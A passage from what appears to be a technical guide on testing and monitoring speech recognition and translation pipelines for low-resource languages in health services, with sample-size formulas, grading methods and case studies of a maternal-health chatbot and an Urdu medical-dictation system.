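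A team starting without data, as with Rohingya, has to decide what to collect for each recording. English translations would suit a direct model and wouldn't require choosing a script. Transcripts would suit a recogniser, and Rohingya readers could check them. If the team can afford both for the same few hours of speech, it can train each design on those recordings and compare the two on speech from its own callers.

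## Testing and monitoring the whole pipeline

Before recording test calls, a team has to decide what counts as success for the caller. On a health line, it might mean that a pregnant woman who reports heavy bleeding hears, in a language she understands, that she should go to hospital now. A pipeline with a low WER and a good BLEU score can still fail to give her that advice.

The team should also rank the possible failures by severity before it sees any results. Telling this caller to rest at home is far worse than sending a healthy woman to hospital, and asking the caller to repeat her question is less serious than either.

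### Recording the test calls

It is better to give test speakers a situation to respond to than a prompt to read aloud, because reading produces clean speech in somebody else's words. For example, the team can describe a baby who has had a fever since last night and won't feed, and ask the speaker to call the service about it. The team knows the right outcome before anyone has transcribed the call, so it can test the pipeline even if nobody agrees how to spell the language. People who can't read can also take part. Speakers may repeat words from the description, but pictures reduce that risk.

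The speakers should cover the dialects and age groups of the service's expected callers, and call on their own phones from where they would normally call. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a framework for testing voice agents, uses a program to play the caller in complete spoken conversations. This is a cheap way to test how an agent recovers from a misunderstanding, but simulated callers can't replace real speakers because they have only the accents that their synthesiser can produce, and many low-resource languages have no good synthesiser.

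Spelling needs a separate test, because recorded calls reach the later stages only in the recogniser's spelling. The team writes each question in several accepted spellings, feeds them to the stages after the recogniser, and counts how often the outcome changes. If people can also type to the service, the test should include every script they use. If 12 of 100 questions get a different outcome in a different spelling, the spelling may be the cause, but language models can also give different answers to identical text. The team should therefore run one spelling twice to see how many outcomes change without a new spelling.

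### How many calls a test needs

If a pipeline succeeds on a share p of n calls, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

When a pipeline succeeds on 90% of test calls, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way with 100 calls and 3 points with 400. A sample of 100 calls is therefore too small to reliably distinguish a pipeline that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 86%.

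The formula is no use when a test finds no failures, because it gives a margin of zero. The team can instead work out the highest failure rate f that would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05, so f ≈ 3 / n

A team that finds no dangerous answers in 150 test calls still can't rule out a rate of about one in 50, which would be 20 a day on a service that takes 1,000 calls a day. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 calls without a dangerous answer.

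Both formulas assume independent calls, but calls from one person tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 10 people record 15 calls each, with a correlation of 0.1 between the outcomes of one person's calls. The 150 calls then provide as much information as 150 / (1 + 14 × 0.1), or about 63, independent ones. Adding speakers usually provides more information than adding calls per speaker.

### Grading the outcomes

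The team runs every recording through the full pipeline with the settings it will use in service and saves each stage's output. The team also runs typed versions of the same questions to measure how much speech adds to the failures. *SEA-HELM Audio* (2026) made this comparison in five languages and found that using speech instead of text lowered scores by less than 11 points on multiple-choice questions in Chinese but by more than 40 points on following instructions in Tamil.

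**Native-speaker panels** can listen to the call and the reply and judge whether the caller got what they needed. They need no transcript, and they can find mistakes in other scores. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), native speakers reviewed about 20 supposed recognition errors in each of Hausa, Dholuo and Chichewa, and for at least one language they judged that none were errors. But panels are slow, and their members may tire or disagree. In *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), Rahman plans a panel of 16 native listeners to judge synthetic Pashto. Some clips will appear twice to check consistency, and two will be in Urdu to check attention.

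**Task success** is easy to grade when the pipeline fills in a form or sorts calls by urgency, because a program can compare the result with the correct one. Spelling then matters mainly in fields such as names, but the check has to cover the whole task. *MTVA-Bench* (2026), a test of the language model inside a voice agent, describes a model that chose the right function for rescheduling a delivery but passed it garbled input. Checking only the choice of function would have counted this as a success.

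**LLM judges** can grade large numbers of open-ended answers. They need both the transcript and a description of the caller's real situation. To discourage unsupported verdicts, *MTVA-Bench* requires its judges to cite a specific message or action for each judgement and to quote any rule they report the agent broke. People should still grade a sample in each language, because judges can mark down correct answers for their form, as one did in the Telugu study.

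**Back-translation** lets developers who don't speak the language check a reply by translating it back into one they do speak. It can hide errors, because a translator that confuses two words the same way in both directions will reproduce the original text. It can also make a good reply look bad if the error is in the back-translation. Some automatic metrics for speech translation compare the translation with a written version of the source, which can be a back-translation or a recogniser's transcript. According to *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, the transcript works better when its WER is low. *How to Evaluate Speech Translation with Source-Aware Neural MT Metrics* (2025) warns that this approach doesn't work for languages without a standardised written form.

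**Metrics computed from speech** avoid the spelling problem. BLASER 2.0, for example, converts the source speech and the translation into lists of numbers and uses them to estimate how well the meanings match. *S2SCORE* (Arya, Bhattacharjee and Prasanna, 2026) proposes a metric that also covers naturalness and similarity to the speaker's voice, and it agreed well with human judgements on five language pairs. But the metric was trained on scores from existing evaluation models rather than on human ratings, so it may share their weaknesses in languages they cover badly. A team would have to check it against native speakers' judgements before relying on it.

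**Weighted error rates** count some words more than others. The score is the total weight of the words the recogniser got wrong, divided by the total weight of the reference. For example, "do not take the tablets with milk" has a total weight of 19 if *not*, *tablets* and *milk* each have a weight of 5 and the other four words each have a weight of 1. Dropping *the* gives 1/19, or 5%, and dropping *not* gives 5/19, or 26%, although ordinary WER is 14% in both cases. People who know the task should choose the weights before the test. The scorer still needs a list of accepted spellings, and the score measures only recognition.

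### Scoring synthetic speech with a recogniser

Developers often check a synthesiser by transcribing its speech with a recogniser and comparing the transcript with the original text. The resulting word error rate includes the recogniser's own mistakes, which can outnumber the synthesiser's for low-resource languages.

In Rahman's Pashto test, the main recogniser had a word error rate of 47.9% on recordings of native speakers and 24.1% on the best synthetic voice. Rahman attributes the difference to the clean, even audio of synthetic speech, which a weak recogniser handles better than natural speech. The lower error rate therefore does not by itself show that listeners would find the synthetic voice easier to understand than a native speaker.

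Scoring becomes circular when the recogniser that grades a system was also used to build it. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) compared 1,248 combinations of system and language using 46 metrics. To grade the spoken translations, they transcribed them all with Whisper large-v3, which was also the first stage of several pipelines. This could favour systems whose speech happens to be easier for Whisper to transcribe. The problem is worse if a synthesiser produces several versions of each sentence and keeps the one that the grading recogniser transcribes best.

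Koudounas and colleagues repeated the scoring on 50 samples per language pair with a different recogniser, and the ranking of the systems stayed much the same (a rank correlation above 0.82). This is reassuring for their ten languages, which include French, Hindi and Japanese, but it is little evidence that the rankings would hold for a language in which every available recogniser is weak. Koudounas and colleagues warn against applying their rankings to low-resource settings without checking them again.

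Native speakers also rated translations of medical dialogues between English and Chinese. They largely agreed on which translations they would trust in real use, but none of the metrics reliably predicted those choices. Some metrics matched other human ratings perfectly, but the comparison covered only four or five systems. A random ranking of four systems has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the human one, so if 46 metrics ranked them at random, about two would match by luck.

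In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) show how to separate recognition errors from synthesis errors in English speech. They ran the same recogniser on human and synthetic readings of the same sentences. In one collection, it missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones in the human readings. They then counted a word as a synthesis error only if none of three recognisers recognised it in any synthetic version. For very rare words, this reduced one synthesiser's measured error rate from 10.1% to 3.4%.

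Borodin and colleagues found that ignoring every word the recogniser misses in human speech discards the words most likely to contain real synthesis errors. Nearly half of the errors that remained after the three-recogniser check were spelling variants, words that sound alike or similar artefacts, such as *Bessy* for *Bessie*, which comparing transcripts cannot resolve. The share would probably be larger in a language with unstable spelling. A team without three decent recognisers should use native listeners instead.

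### Tracing failures and reporting them

The team can find which stage failed by applying oracle substitution to each failed call, correcting first the words, then the spelling and then the translation. The first correction that fixes the outcome points to the cause, though two stages may both have contributed.

Testers should then report results separately for each group of speakers. Suppose the pipeline succeeds for 282 of 300 callers who speak one dialect and 78 of 100 who speak another. Overall success is 90%, but it is 94% for the first dialect and 78% for the second. The margin of error for the second is about 8 points, so the 16-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Testers should also break down each group's failures by severity, because missing an emergency is much worse than asking a caller to repeat a question.

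### A maternal-health chatbot in India

*Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests a WhatsApp chatbot for women who write in English, Hindi or Assamese. The chatbot first checks whether a message describes an emergency and, if so, sends a fixed reply that experts wrote. Otherwise, GPT-4 Turbo usually writes an answer based on medical guidelines.

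To test the first step, the project's health partners created 150 patient profiles and specified how urgent each one was. The researchers generated a message from each profile:

| | Treated as an emergency | Not treated as one |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 78 | 12 |
| Not an emergency | 9 | 51 |

The chatbot caught 78 of 90 emergencies, a recall of 86.7%, with a 95% interval of about 78% to 92%. It caught 43 of the 45 cases that needed help immediately (95.6%) and 35 of the 45 that needed it the same day (77.8%). Even 43 out of 45 is compatible with a true rate of about 85%.

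Recall was almost the same in all three languages. However, the accuracy reported for each language is higher than the table's overall 86.0%, so the breakdown can't come from the same 150 results.

The researchers also had 781 real questions from users. The chatbot answered 17 of them with a fixed message, which in 4 cases was an emergency message. Three experts agreed with all 4. The paper reports this as no missed emergencies, but the experts checked only the 17 questions that triggered a fixed message, so they couldn't have found an emergency among the other 764. They did find that the chatbot had wrongly refused a vague description of pain as off-topic when it might have been a crisis.

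Gemini Pro graded the answers to all 781 questions. An early version of this judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. It penalised "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and marked India-specific advice as wrong. Giving it the guideline passages behind each answer helped, but its agreement with the experts on correctness was still only 0.31, compared with 0.45 among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Jha and colleagues therefore used the judge to compare versions of the chatbot and relied on experts for safety. The experts found no serious safety problems in 59 answers, though the true rate of such problems could still be as high as 6.1%.

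None of this tests speech. One of the chatbot's rules looks for the word *baby* followed by *not mov-*, as in "my baby is not moving". If a recogniser dropped *not*, the message would become the reassuring "my baby is moving" and the rule would no longer apply. A second check, which compares the message's meaning with a list of symptoms, might still catch it. The generated messages may also be spelled more regularly than real ones, so the 86.7% may not hold for the many ways people write romanised Hindi. A team could test the effects of both speech recognition and spelling by asking women to describe the same 150 situations aloud and in their own typing. With only 90 emergencies, though, a drop of a few percentage points would be hard to distinguish from chance.

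### Spoken medical records in Urdu

*System X* (Mustafa, Ammara and colleagues, 2025) tested a speech pipeline in daily use at a hospital in Pakistan. For seven months, 26 doctors and nurses used a phone app to dictate patients' histories in Urdu, English or a mixture. The researchers' tuned version of Whisper wrote the Urdu in Latin letters, and GPT-4 turned the transcript into a medical record. The staff created 502 records, and the researchers evaluated 297 of them, leaving out incomplete records and those they had used to develop the system.

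Three researchers transcribed the recordings and filled in the same records by hand. WER was 32%, but about half came from Whisper repeating phrases such as "surgical history is not significant". Without the repeats it was 16.2%, and the repeats caused no errors in the records. WER also counted *kertay*, *krte*, *krtay* and *krty* as four different words, although all are spellings of the Urdu word for "do". The study didn't use a scorer that accepts spelling variants, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors were real.

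In the records, 96.2% of the fields were right, which would still leave about three wrong fields per record. This estimate assumes about 83 fields per record, the average in the 50 records that the researchers later used to compare language models (4,155 fields in total).

A senior gynaecologist sorted the wrong fields by what a doctor could do about them:

| Kind of error | Share of all fields | Example |
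|---|---|---|
| Harmless | under 1% | Misspelled place of birth |
| Doctor can spot and correct it | under 1% | *Duplascon* for the drug Duphaston |
| Doctor can't spot it without the recording | under 2.5% | Two abortions instead of one |

These figures imply that the last kind made up about half to two-thirds of the errors, which is one or two fields in a typical record.

The accuracy figure may also overstate how well the system works. The researchers set it to write "No" for anything the doctor didn't mention, so a field that is "No" for most patients is easy to get right. The same setting can turn a recognition error into false information. If the recogniser missed the words "allergic to penicillin", the record could state that the patient had no allergy. A separate score for the fields the doctor mentioned would show how often this happens.

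The system also raised 335 warnings about possible risks, and two gynaecologists rated 96.3% of them medically accurate and 93.9% relevant to the patient. The study doesn't report how many women with a danger sign got no warning, which the Indian test measured with its 90 emergencies.

The speakers were health workers dictating under fixed headings, which is easier for a recogniser to transcribe than a patient's own account. They could read the transcript and type answers to GPT-4's questions about unclear words. The researchers hope to extend the system to traditional birth attendants, most of whom can't read, so a test with them would need spoken questions and answers.

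### Watching a live service

Live calls have no reference transcripts, but a program can still detect some faults. It can flag transcripts that are empty, repeat a phrase, have a low SFR or are too long for the recording. It can also flag calls in which the caller hangs up early or asks the same question again.

The team should first test each alarm on calls that went well. In Rahman's study, Whisper large-v3 didn't identify any of the Pashto audio as Pashto, while two other language identifiers recognised 89% and 99% of it. An alarm based on Whisper would have gone off every time. An alarm based on SFR would not have gone off even when an Urdu voice read out the Pashto text, because the transcripts still scored 100%.

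These alarms won't catch a fluent wrong answer, so native speakers should also grade a random sample of calls, including ones that raised no alarm. If they review only flagged calls, the team can't estimate how many failures the alarms miss. The team should also keep its test recordings and rerun them whenever a supplier updates a stage, since a newer recogniser can be worse for a particular language, as happened with Whisper and Georgian.

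### Reading the question back and handing over

Before answering, the service can ask the caller to confirm its interpretation of the question. Reading out the transcript checks only the recogniser, because if the translator mistranslated a correctly recognised word, the caller would still hear their own question and confirm it. It is safer to have the last stage restate the question and translate that back into the caller's language, for example "You want to know what causes ringworm. Is that right?" The extra translation can introduce errors, so some callers will reject a question that the service had interpreted correctly.

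Reading back takes time, so a service might use it only when confidence is low or a mistake could do harm. After two failed attempts, the service should pass the call to a person, because another try with the same recogniser is unlikely to help. It should also do so when the caller asks for one or mentions a danger sign, even if the system's confidence is high.

The person who takes over needs the recording as well as the text. The experts in *CataractBot* received only a translation. If nobody is available, the fallback message has to be in the caller's language. The fixed emergency messages in Jha and colleagues' chatbot were all in English, so a woman who wrote in Assamese could have received urgent advice she couldn't read.

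### Unanswered questions and wrong answers

A service can reduce wrong answers by answering only when its confidence is above a threshold, but it then leaves more questions unanswered. Suppose it takes 1,000 calls, with these invented results:

| Confidence | Calls | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 490 | 10 |
| Medium | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| Low | 200 | 120 | 80 |

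If the service answers every call, it gives 120 wrong answers. Refusing the low-confidence calls prevents 80 of these but leaves 200 callers without an answer, 120 of whom would have received a correct one. Refusing the medium-confidence calls as well prevents only 30 more wrong answers and leaves another 300 callers without an answer.

The best threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. If a wrong answer is k times as bad as no answer, the service should answer only when the chance of being wrong is below 1/k. With k = 5, the limit is 20%, so the service should answer the medium group (10% wrong) but not the low group (40% wrong). With k = 20, the limit is 5%, so it should answer only the high group.

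The value of k varies with the question, because a wrong answer about opening hours wastes a journey, while one about bleeding in pregnancy could kill someone. Jha and colleagues' partners preferred to refuse some valid questions rather than risk an unsuitable reply to a dangerous symptom. The researchers also note that too many emergency referrals cause anxiety and unnecessary hospital visits.

Giving no answer can also harm callers who have nowhere else to turn. If staff take over the 200 low-confidence calls in every 1,000 and each takes five minutes, they need nearly 17 hours. Adding the medium-confidence calls raises that to almost 42 hours. A service without enough staff may have to accept a lower confidence threshold for harmless questions so that staff can handle the dangerous ones.

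A single confidence threshold can also put some groups of callers at a disadvantage. Because spelling variants lower a recogniser's confidence, speakers of a dialect with unstable spelling would get fewer answers even when the recogniser identified their words equally well. The team can group spelling variants before calculating confidence, then check on graded calls whether the same score corresponds to the same chance of a right answer in each dialect. If it doesn't, each dialect needs its own threshold.
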